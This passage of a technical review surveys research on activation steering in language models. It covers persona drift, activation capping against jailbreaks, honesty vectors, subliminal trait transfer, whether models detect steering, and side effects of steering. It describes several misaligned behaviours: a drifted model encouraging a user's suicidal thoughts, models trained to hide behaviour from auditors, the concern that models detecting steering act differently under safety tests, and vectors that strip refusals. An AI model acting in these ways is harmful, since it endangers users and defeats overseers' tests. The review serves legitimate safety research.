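Models can drift from their usual character without anyone trying to change it. Li and colleagues (2024), cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift inside three models with 27 to 70 billion weights. The Assistant Axis is the difference between a model's average activations when it behaves normally and its average activations when it plays up to 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant.

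Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing, but moved towards the role-playing end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on gradual build-up, although earlier replies also influence what users say next.

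Drift matters for safety because models further from the Assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Other factors also mattered, since the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping. Like the conditional operation described earlier, it leaves most activations alone. If an activation's component along the axis falls below a threshold, capping raises it to the threshold:

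h′ = h − v · min(vᵀh − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the threshold. With τ = 2, a component of 0.5 along v increases by 1.5 to reach the threshold, while a component of 3 stays the same. Replacing min with max sets an upper limit instead of a lower one.

The team had to cap several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They set the threshold near the average for ordinary assistant replies, so capping probably adjusts many normal replies too. Capping cut harmful responses to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four capability tests, but the team used these same tests to choose the layers and threshold, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. The jailbreaks were single prompts, and the evidence for long conversations comes from case studies. In one, Llama drifted until it encouraged a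 distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this behaviour.

### Fifteen and twenty turns

*Persona Cartography* compared capping, a system prompt and a LoRA adapter as ways to reduce openness in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring the trait over 15-turn conversations. The system prompt lowered openness at first, but it drifted back to the unmodified model's level. Openness stayed low throughout with both capping and the adapter. Coherence was slightly higher with the adapter than with capping.

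The researchers did not match the strengths of the three methods, so a stronger system prompt might have lasted longer. They also ran at most 20 conversations per method, and the unmodified model's openness varied widely. The test suggests that the effects of capping and weight changes can last for 15 turns, but it does not show which lasts longer.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compared steering methods over 20 turns, scoring how well replies expressed a target concept while remaining fluent. The paper's own method removes directions that the target shares with other concepts from the vector before steering. It sustained a score of 80% over the 20 turns and eventually matched a system prompt, while the other steering methods drifted.

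The team's method kept expression of the concept near its maximum, so the missing 20% was probably mostly a loss of fluency. In the openness test, by contrast, the trait itself weakened under the system prompt. A long test of steering therefore needs to measure text quality as well as the trait.

### Steering to the fiftieth paragraph

Altered activations build up in the cache, which could make the text deteriorate. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, cites a finding by Kang and colleagues (2026) that editing activations at every token made output incoherent after a few turns. Vitenko tested whether less frequent edits do the same.

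Vitenko tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering and often interrupts itself with doubts such as "Wait". A vector that discourages these doubts was added only at paragraph breaks, which make up about 3–5% of tokens. On 120 mathematics problems, the model without steering opened 16% of the first five paragraphs with doubt, and 47% of paragraphs 31 to 50. With steering, the share did not exceed 0.5% at any position up to the fiftieth paragraph. A random vector of the same length had little effect.

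Vitenko isolated the effect of the cache by running the exact text of 789 steered answers through the model again, with and without the vector. The vector strongly changed the probability of the token right after each break where it was added. It could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and 99.1% of their probabilities changed by less than 20%. Steering had therefore kept working because the software kept adding the vector, not because the effect of earlier additions remained in the cache.

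These results may not apply to a trait such as honesty, which is harder to measure than the presence of certain English words. Steering also shortened the answers, so fewer reached the later positions.

#### Error-correcting basins

A model's layers may limit the damage from steering. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) rotated activations from ordinary text in small steps, keeping their length constant. At each step, they measured how far the output of the next few layers moved. The output moved relatively little near the original activation, so the layers brought slightly different inputs closer together. Between two activations from ordinary text, there was usually a region where the output moved much more.

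The team calls the regions of little movement "basins". In their account, later layers pull a slightly disturbed activation back towards a natural region, and steering works by moving the activation across a ridge into a different basin. This adds a corrective process to Xu and colleagues' off-manifold explanation, in which large pushes take activations to places that later layers handle badly.

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant replies occupied different basins along the refusal direction. When researchers asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its reply into the refusal basin, it refused, and the activations for later tokens fell into that basin without further steering. This was a single example, but the researchers also ran a larger test on steering from English to Chinese. They adjusted the steering strength for each token so that its activation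 landed at the bottom of the Chinese basin. On a new source of text, the model's top prediction was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The gain is small, but it suggests that the basins affect what the model writes.

The account fits some of Vitenko's results. Vitenko's vectors were as long as the activations, and adding a random vector of that length turns an activation by about 45 degrees. In the models Finlayson and colleagues examined, basins extended about 90 degrees in random directions, so later layers should be able to correct such a push. In Vitenko's results, random vectors did leave the amount of doubt almost unchanged. A vector aimed at doubt could still push the activation out of its basin if the edge is closer in that direction. It could do so as easily at the fiftieth paragraph as at the first, because each push acts on a newly computed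 activation.

But Vitenko did not look for basins, and the account alone does not explain how one steered token can change a whole reply. Vitenko's cache test suggests that the effect may persist through the text of the reply. Once a reply opens with a refusal, those words make further refusal likely. A confident paragraph of mathematics does less to prevent doubt in the next paragraph, which may be why Vitenko's method steers at every break.

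### Contrary prompts

Some users will also deliberately write prompts that work against a trait. Maiya and colleagues tested their 11 characters by adding eight instructions to 500 prompts, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and respond naturally. A classifier then predicted which character had written each reply. It often failed to identify characters set by a system prompt. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and character training held up best on average.

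The classifier gives higher scores to replies in a recognizable style, even when they are exaggerated, which should favour steering. In a separate comparison, a judge model rated the trained models' replies as more coherent than the steered ones 78–94% of the time. Character training's advantage is therefore unlikely to come from exaggeration.

A second test checked whether a character-trained model would return to its character after an out-of-character answer. The original model answered a question in its usual assistant style, the user asked it to "Tell me more", and the character-trained model wrote the next reply. The table shows the classifier's F1 score for recognizing the intended character, which penalizes both missed and mistaken identifications and equals 1 when there are none.

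| Model | Preference training only | Full character training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The stage of full character training in which the model writes about itself and talks to itself made the characters much more resistant to the contrary answer. The test did not include steering or system prompts, so we can't use it to rank the three methods. It also involved only one out-of-character reply, whereas a real conversation might contain dozens.

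#### How much contrary text it takes

The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to steering strength and examples in the prompt also gives an estimate of when contrary text will outweigh steering. The log-odds that a reply shows a trait are

am + b + γNᵖ

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples of the trait in the context, b is the model's starting tendency, and a, γ and p are fitted to data. Suppose b is −1, γ is 1 and p is 0.5. Without steering, a single example of sycophancy brings the log-odds to zero, so a sycophantic reply is as likely as not. If steering lowers the log-odds by 3, it takes 16 examples to reach the same point, because √16 = 4.

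Steering delays the tipping point but doesn't remove it. In this formula, a weight change that lowered b by 3 would have the same effect. The evidence for the formula comes from yes-or-no questions, so the formula may not predict when a model will stop showing a trait in an open conversation.

### Models that correct themselves

A steered model sometimes writes text that counters the steering, even without a contrary prompt. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated concepts. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant explanation. The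 vector was still active during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to a law of optics.

The team calls this endogenous steering resistance. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers, and its final attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all answers. In the other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion weights, fewer than 1% of answers improved. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. The team counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed any model that returned to the subject without comment.

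A model can restart its answer without detecting the vector, evidently just from reading the off-topic text. When given the off-topic beginning of a steered answer, an unsteered copy of Llama restarted 7.0–13.5% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in the same test. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's, so steering evidently made correction harder.

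What happens after the restart is less clear. The team scored how relevant Llama's text was while steering continued:

- With no earlier text to build on, it scored 8.7.
- After a relevant passage written without steering, it scored 30.4.
- The text that Llama wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5.

Relevant text in the context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger cue than an ordinary relevant passage, or from internal processes that help the model stay on the subject. Switching off 26 internal features associated with self-correction reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%.

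Developers can make this resistance more common. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised its restart rate to 31.7% and its rate of improved answers to 14.8%. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

Resistance to steering could protect a model from an attacker who steers it towards harm, but it could also undermine a developer's steering to prevent harm. McKenzie and colleagues tested neither case. Their vectors pushed answers onto obviously wrong subjects, while a sycophantic answer can stay on the subject. A model that recovers from talk of body positions may therefore not recover from steering towards or away from sycophancy.

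### Whether models notice steering

Researchers sometimes use steering to test how a model behaves under conditions that are hard to create with prompts. Such tests usually assume that the model can't detect the change to its activations. This seems mostly true of models without special training. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) found that seven such models reported an added vector at most 8% of the time, and it cites Lindsey (2025), which earlier found detection unreliable in Anthropic's Claude models.

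Models can be trained to detect steering vectors. After fine-tuning, the best model detected 95.5% of the added vectors and raised no false alarms. Detection fell to almost zero for vectors whose directions were very different from those used in training, so the models had learned to recognize a family of directions rather than interference in general.

Detection also did not help the models resist. When the researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the untrained ones. Part of the gap arose because strong steering made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training itself also weakened safety, raising one model's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% before any steering. The extra susceptibility may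 therefore be a side effect of fine-tuning and not a result of detection.

These findings give little reason to expect that a model steered to stay honest or candid would cancel the vector's effect just by detecting it. Detection is a greater risk for safety tests, because a model that could detect steering might behave differently, and the test would then misrepresent its behaviour in ordinary use. Evaluators who rely on steering should therefore check whether the model can report it, and compare the results with tests that don't change the activations.

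## Transfer to new tasks, other models and models trained on the outputs

Developers extract a steering vector from one model with one set of prompts, but they may want to use it on other tasks or in another model. Traits can also spread unintentionally when a model is trained on text that another model wrote.

### Which behaviours respond to steering

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five categories. They added each steering vector at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for the target behaviour from 0 to 100. For comparison, they prompted the same model to adopt each behaviour.

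| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as sycophancy and deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates and vegans | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results in the fifth category, formatting, were mixed. Steering produced double spacing but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters. Among single behaviours, steering had its largest advantage on hallucination, where it scored over 60 points higher than prompting. It scored 40 to 60 points lower than prompting on Marie Curie and the doctor persona.

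Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but cannot supply the knowledge that an identity requires. This is plausible for Marie Curie but less so for a pirate, because imitating a pirate requires little more than vocabulary, and a pirate vector worked very well in the preventative steering experiments by Grant and colleagues. Bas and Novak used the same layer for every behaviour, so a poor choice of layer may explain some of the failures.

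Steered replies were also much less coherent and relevant than prompted ones. Across all trials, they averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance to the question, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted replies. Steering therefore matches prompting on personality and misalignment only if text quality is ignored.

### Predicting which vectors will work

Bas and Novak tested whether steering works better when the two sets of examples are further apart, which would help predict whether a vector will work. They found no relationship across the 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045).

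Distance alone may be the wrong measure, because it ignores how widely the activations are scattered. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used a signal-to-noise ratio instead:

ratio = (distance between the two averages)² / (total variance of both sets)

If the averages for sycophantic and candid answers are 4 units apart and the total variance is 16, the ratio is 4²/16 = 1. If the averages for another trait are only 2 units apart but the total variance is 1, the ratio is 2²/1 = 4, so the shorter vector is more promising.

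Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the model's answers. The correlation was still 0.74 after the researchers controlled for differences between datasets or between layers. They also built artificial activations with a known trait direction. The ratio was high when the extracted vector lay close to that direction, which suggests that noisy examples produce vectors that point the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed the same way and the two sets formed separate clusters.

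The two correlations are not directly comparable. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, while Bas and Novak scored free text, where a strong vector can also ruin the reply. Bhattarai and Alhanai also took their test questions from the same datasets as the vectors, so a high ratio does not show that a vector will work on unfamiliar prompts.

### Unfamiliar prompts

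Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 multiple-choice datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each question, they measured how much the model's preference for the target answer rose as they strengthened the vector.

Even on familiar prompts, the averages hid large differences between questions. In several datasets, steering pushed the model away from the target answer on almost half of the questions. This was partly due to the format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was "A" and others when it was "B", although the researchers had balanced the letters in the data. Many datasets also favoured "Yes" over "No".

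The team then altered the prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the altered ones too, but steering was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt. This is a problem for safety, because developers most need steering when a prompt makes the model behave unusually.

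More recent results on honesty are better. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses a vector extracted from 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and either admitted or concealed it when the affected user asked. The paper applies the vector to Llama-3.3-70B with two conditional rules. The target rule, described earlier, moves activations on the dishonest side of a boundary to a fixed value. The mirror rule moves them across the boundary by an amount proportional to their distance from it.

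They then tested the vector on tasks that had little in common with those scenarios:

- MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Honesty rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target rule and 75.5% with the mirror rule.
- In the game Among Us, impostors win by deceiving the crew. When the researchers steered only the impostors, the crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target rule and 80% with the mirror rule.
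- AuditBench contains models trained to hide a particular behaviour. An investigating model uncovered the behaviour 42–44% of the time without steering and 83–91% of the time when it could steer the suspect towards honesty.

The researchers attribute the Among Us result to honesty rather than worse play, arguing that their rules preserve capability. But the target rule lowered this model's MMLU score by about 16 points, so weaker reasoning may explain some of its impostors' losses. The mirror rule's 80% figure is more convincing because that rule lowered the score by only about three points.

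These results come from a much larger model and a single trait, so they do not refute the earlier ones. The extraction method may also have helped. The honesty vector came from whole replies, while Tan and colleagues recorded activations at the answer letter, where the format can easily affect the vector. A vector has to represent the trait itself, not the form of the examples, to work on new tasks.

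### Models with a common ancestor

A steering vector is a list of numbers whose meanings depend on the model, so copying a vector into another model makes sense only if both models use the same internal coordinates. Models descended from the same weights often do. For example, the trait vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues took from early checkpoints still worked in the finished assistant, and personality adapters worked on blends of a base model and its assistant version.

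*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of transfer more precisely, but for mathematical reasoning rather than a trait. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's mathematics, then moved the vectors between versions of the same model. In the table, 1 means the transferred vectors helped as much as vectors trained on the receiving model, and 0 means they did not help.

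| Model | From base to instruction-tuned | From instruction-tuned to base |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

The vectors transferred better from a base model to its descendant than in the other direction. Vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned version worse (−0.34), even though the two models share an ancestor. Part of the vectors' effect is quite superficial. A vector trained only for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly made the model begin its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt gave about three-quarters of the vector's improvement. Success with reasoning vectors is therefore weak evidence about honesty or sycophancy.

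#### An honesty vector after harmful fine-tuning

Researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data until it became broadly misaligned, then steered it with the honesty vector they had extracted from the original model.

| Version of Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty on MASK | Misaligned answers | Average alignment (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0.0% | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 46.2% | 40.7% | 45.2 |
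| Fine-tuned, steered with target rule | 79.4% | 24.2% | 60.9 |
| Fine-tuned, steered with mirror rule | 74.6% | 20.8% | 60.6 |

Honesty rose well above its original level, to within about two points of the level the same vector had produced in the original model, so fine-tuning had barely weakened the vector's effect on honesty. But at least half of the misaligned answers remained, which is not surprising because a model can sincerely recommend something reckless. An honesty vector can correct dishonesty in a misaligned model, but it does not reliably correct other kinds of misalignment.

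The researchers conclude that harmful fine-tuning does not rotate the honesty direction, but the model's behaviour alone cannot establish this. If the direction had turned by 45 degrees, the old vector would still have 71% of its length along the new one, and steering more strongly could make up the difference. Comparing the old vector with one extracted from the fine-tuned model would show whether the direction had turned. For a developer, it matters more that a vector from a trusted version of a model can remain useful in a later, untrusted version.

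### From small models to large ones

Models of different sizes have residual streams of different widths, so a vector from one does not even fit into the other. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, learned a translation between Gemma-2-2B, whose stream has 2,304 numbers per token, and Gemma-2-9B, whose stream has 3,584. They ran both models on the same text and fitted a matrix A and a constant p so that

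h_large ≈ A·h_small + p

A steering vector is the difference between two activations, so p should cancel out and A alone should translate the vector. However, the paper's formula also adds p.

The main test used a vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. After translation, the small model's vector had about the same effect on the large model as the large model's own vector, though the team used only 15 prompts at each strength. On multiple-choice trait questions from the study by Tan and colleagues, the large model's scores with the translated vector correlated highly with its scores with its own vector. This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same model answering the same questions would give similar scores even if neither vector had much effect.

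The method requires a lot of text (ten million tokens for the base models) but no examples of the trait from the large model. Bello and colleagues leave open whether it would work across a much larger gap in size, such as from 100 million weights to 70 billion. They expect differences in how model families split text into tokens to be an obstacle to transfer between families. They also cite concurrent research in which translations of this simple form had mixed or negative results.

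### Across model families

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, ran 300 ordinary prompts, called anchors, through every model and described each steering vector by its similarity to the activations for those anchors. The resulting 300 numbers mean roughly the same thing in any model, so Kim and Han did not need to train a translation between models.

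In a simplified case, suppose there are two anchors, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model. A refusal vector of (0.6, 0.8) has similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 to them. If the same anchors have activations (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in a second model, the refusal vector there should be

0.6 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

With 300 overlapping anchors, the reconstruction is only approximate.

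Kim and Han compared vectors for ten behaviours in five model families. In the shared coordinates, vectors for the same behaviour had an average cosine of 0.79 across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi. Gemma's vectors had an average cosine of only 0.19 with those of the other four, so not all families share the same structure. Bello and colleagues succeeded with Gemma, which suggests that models within a family can be similar to each other but differ from those in other families.

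They then averaged the refusal vectors from the other four families and reconstructed the result in Mistral. On prompts like those used for extraction, Mistral's refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher when they strongly added this vector than when they strongly subtracted it. The difference was 43 and 46 points on two other sets. The change from the unsteered model would be smaller. A random vector had almost no effect. Vectors for sentiment and emotion also worked, but those for bias had erratic effects. The steering tests did not include sycophancy or honesty.

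In principle, the method needs no labelled examples from the target model, but Kim and Han used such examples to choose the layer. They computed each model's own vectors from labelled examples and chose its layer by how well those vectors matched the other families' vectors. A developer without labelled examples might choose a worse layer, because the best layer varies between families. The honesty vector worked best 29–40% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B but halfway through Qwen3.6-27B.

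### Subliminal learning

Traits can also pass from one model to another through training data, even if the data do not mention them. In a paper published in *Nature* in 2026, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers. The student began to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning.

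Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect with two vectors:

v_teacher = mean activations with the trait prompt − mean activations with a neutral prompt

v_student = mean activations after fine-tuning − mean activations before

Telling the teacher to love an animal has much the same effect as adding v_teacher to its activations. The team proposes that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights so that the weights add a similar vector on every run.

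Suppose adding the owl vector also makes the model slightly more likely to write 7 after 3. The teacher's numbers will contain this pattern. A student can learn the pattern by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for owls. In an unrelated model, the owl vector might affect other digits, so learning to write 7 after 3 would not make that model prefer owls.

Several experiments support this account. As training proceeded, the change in the student's activations came to point in nearly the same direction as v_teacher. Adding v_student to the original model produced the preference without fine-tuning, and undoing the student's change along v_student removed more than half of the effect. When the researchers removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait reached the student. When they steered the teacher with the vector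 instead of prompting it, the student still acquired the trait.

The account also helps predict which traits will spread. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn preferences for the animals that the original model came to prefer most under steering. Steering had no effect on the model's preference for four of the animals, and none of those preferences transferred. Students also learned to imitate random steering vectors, but this did not give them a recognizable trait.

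Transfer can depend on the training method. In three models, the preference did not transfer when the team trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Other researchers have called subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA for this reason, but Blank and colleagues believe that full fine-tuning also copies the vector, though too weakly to notice. Transfer also failed with plain gradient descent, in which a few weights with very large gradients masked the signal, but worked with Adam, a common training method that scales the update for each weight. Blank and colleagues cannot fully explain this, and another group reports success with plain gradient descent.

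When a student model is trained on a teacher's number sequences, transfer mostly requires the two to share a starting model. This may matter less when the data are ordinary language, where one group has found transfer between different architectures.

### Ten generations of students

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences that contained no words. They repeated the last two steps, using each student as the next teacher, until they had ten generations of students in each of three separate lineages.

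The researchers asked each model 20 questions about choosing an animal and counted the answers that mentioned owls. They also used a probe to measure how far each model's activations had moved from the original model's in the direction of owl-loving teachers. To keep the probe independent of the lineage being tested, they built the direction for each lineage from the teachers of the other two lineages.

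| Model | Answers mentioning owls | Probe, as a share of the teacher's value |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First student | 0.556 | 0.71–0.80 |
| Tenth student | 0.211 | 0.575 |

The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so the trait survived ten rounds of training on numbers. The probe's reading fell much less than the behaviour did, perhaps partly because of the S-shaped relation between activations and behaviour described earlier.

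Whether the students mentioned owls also depended on the system prompt. All the students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers left it empty, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but the probe still gave a positive reading on every question. The researchers then took the difference between these students' activations and the original model's, and added it to the original model's activations. With the system prompt still empty, the original model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers. The same procedure with a control student, whose lineage had never had the trait, produced no mentions of owls. The added vector was almost as long as the activations themselves, so although the result shows that the students still carried information about the trait, it doesn't show that the trait would easily reappear in normal use.

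These lineages may not be typical. The team chose two of the three because the filter kept most of their data, but the share it kept ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% of a teacher's output, depending on the random seed used to train the teacher. In another lineage, where the filter kept little data, the trait disappeared. The probe is also of limited use for detecting unknown traits, since building it requires teachers known to have the trait.

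### Repeated fine-tuning on visible traits

Most text that models write is not filtered down to numbers, so later models can learn traits directly from it, even if they don't share an ancestor with the model that wrote it. Maiya and colleagues used replies from GLM 4.5 Air to train the same characters into models from three other families.

A trait might grow stronger each time models train on their predecessors' text. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment, superstitious optimism and a mystical, emotional style they call "bliss". They fine-tuned a first model to show a trait, had it write new examples, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those, and repeated the cycle. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points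 out of 100 higher than the first model's.

In supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly stayed level or faded. With enough examples, bliss lasted for 20 cycles without growing. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of conversations, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. These exceptions were fragile. For example, superstitious optimism grew in one set-up that began with 24 examples, but almost disappeared by the sixth cycle when it began with 26. Amplified models also tended to become less coherent, and the most optimistic one wrote little except lucky emojis.

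In preference training, by contrast, superstitious optimism and bliss grew in many runs, sometimes to an extreme, and often with less loss of coherence than in supervised fine-tuning. In each cycle of these runs, the researchers treated the latest model's replies as preferred and the original model's as rejected, then continued training the latest model. When each cycle started from the original model instead, the traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and they stopped growing after the second cycle.

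The training error for direct preference optimization may explain this. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for matching its predecessor's text, with little reward for going further. Preference training rewards it for widening the gap between preferred and rejected replies, which can carry it past its predecessor, and these gains can accumulate when training continues from the same weights. The experiment assumes that users always prefer the newest model's replies, which is probably too pessimistic. But a company that repeatedly updates one model on user ratings could amplify a trait if users consistently reward it. Restarting from an earlier model would be a simple precaution.

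## Side effects on capability, refusal and other traits

Making a chatbot less sycophantic can also reduce its capability, make its text less coherent, change what it refuses, or affect another trait, such as rudeness. Any of these can happen without the others, so each needs its own test.

### Broken text with good test scores

*Steering at the Source* shows that steering can make a model's replies incoherent without greatly lowering its scores on capability benchmarks. It steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six traits, including evil, sycophancy, hallucination and humour. MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.5% of its original level for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the replies were incoherent. Instruction-following scores (IFEval) fell modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower strengths. Amplifying a trait made the text incoherent at lower strengths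 than suppressing it did.

According to the paper, a vector added to the residual stream also amplifies unrelated information, because the stream carries everything the model has computed so far. The researchers therefore looked for the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) that contributed most to the persona vectors. In each model, three heads in a single layer stood out for all six traits. They then compared steering only these heads with steering the residual stream, using the average trait score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads reached 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the feed-forward step.

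Steering the three heads scored best in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The exceptions on Llama were attempts to make it more evil, more sycophantic or more prone to hallucination. When the researchers amplified harmful traits like these, steering the residual stream also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did, so the best place to steer for coherence is not always the best for capability. The method may also be harder to use on larger models, because heads of this kind were spread over several layers in the two that the researchers checked, which had 12 and 30 billion weights.

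### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the Big Five

*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of strengthening each of the Big Five traits: prompting the model with examples of all five traits, fine-tuning it with LoRA, and adding a steering vector. A classifier measured the trait. The side-effect tests were MMLU, GAIA (reasoning tasks for general assistants) and BBQ, which measures social bias in questions whose context doesn't settle the answer. The table averages the changes over the five traits, in points. For bias, it averages the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction.

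| Model and method | Trait | MMLU | GAIA | Size of bias change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, prompting | +69 | −7 | +8 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, LoRA | +74 | −7 | −6 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-2B, steering | +39 | −26 | −7 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompting | +65 | −2 | −2 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | +75 | −1 | +2 | 9 |

On Gemma, steering lost more than three times as many MMLU points as LoRA and changed the traits about half as much. On Llama, LoRA had almost no effect on task performance. The team did not steer Llama, so the evidence for heavy losses from steering comes from one small model. These results differ from the paper's abstract, which describes fine-tuning as the method that changes traits most but reduces task performance.

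On Gemma, prompting and steering raised agreeableness by similar amounts (50 and 44 points), but MMLU fell by 7 points with prompting and 45 with steering. For openness, steering reduced MMLU the least, by 3 points compared with 7 for prompting and 9 for LoRA, but this is mostly because it raised openness by only 10 points.

The tests could have exaggerated the losses. Handa and colleagues chose steering strengths for their effect on the trait, not to preserve capability. They also had the models write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions, so steering could lower scores by making the writing worse, even if the model could otherwise have answered correctly. GAIA had only 53 questions, so each was worth almost two percentage points, and every benchmark result comes from a single run.

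In the bias results, steering Gemma towards agreeableness or neuroticism moved its answers about 30 points away from stereotypes, while steering it towards conscientiousness moved them 22 points towards stereotypes. An ordinary average would partly hide these side effects because the shifts go in opposite directions. The openness vector also picked up patterns of conscientiousness, so Handa and colleagues kept only clear examples of openness and added a second vector that contrasted the two traits. The 10-point gain in openness came after this correction.

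Agreeableness, which the study defines as cooperation, trust and empathy, is the closest of the five traits to warmth. Fine-tuning for it lowered MMLU scores by 13 points for Gemma and 3 points for Llama. Neither MMLU nor GAIA measures whether a more agreeable model also goes along with users' mistakes, so a developer who trains a chatbot to be warmer should test for sycophancy directly.

### Eleven side effects at once

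In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released a much broader test suite. It covers 19 forms of activation steering, two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. The eleven side-effect measures are:

- language quality: relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency
- capability: MMLU, language understanding, simple mathematics and IFEval
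- safety and reliability: truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones

For a measure on which higher is better, the damage is

damage = (score before − score after) / length of the scale

and the sign flips for a measure on which lower is better. The overall score is the plain average of the eleven results. Suppose steering raises compliance with harmful requests from 10% to 60% and changes nothing else. The damage on that measure is 0.5, but the overall score is only 0.5/11, or about 0.05. A method can therefore have a good average and still be unsafe.

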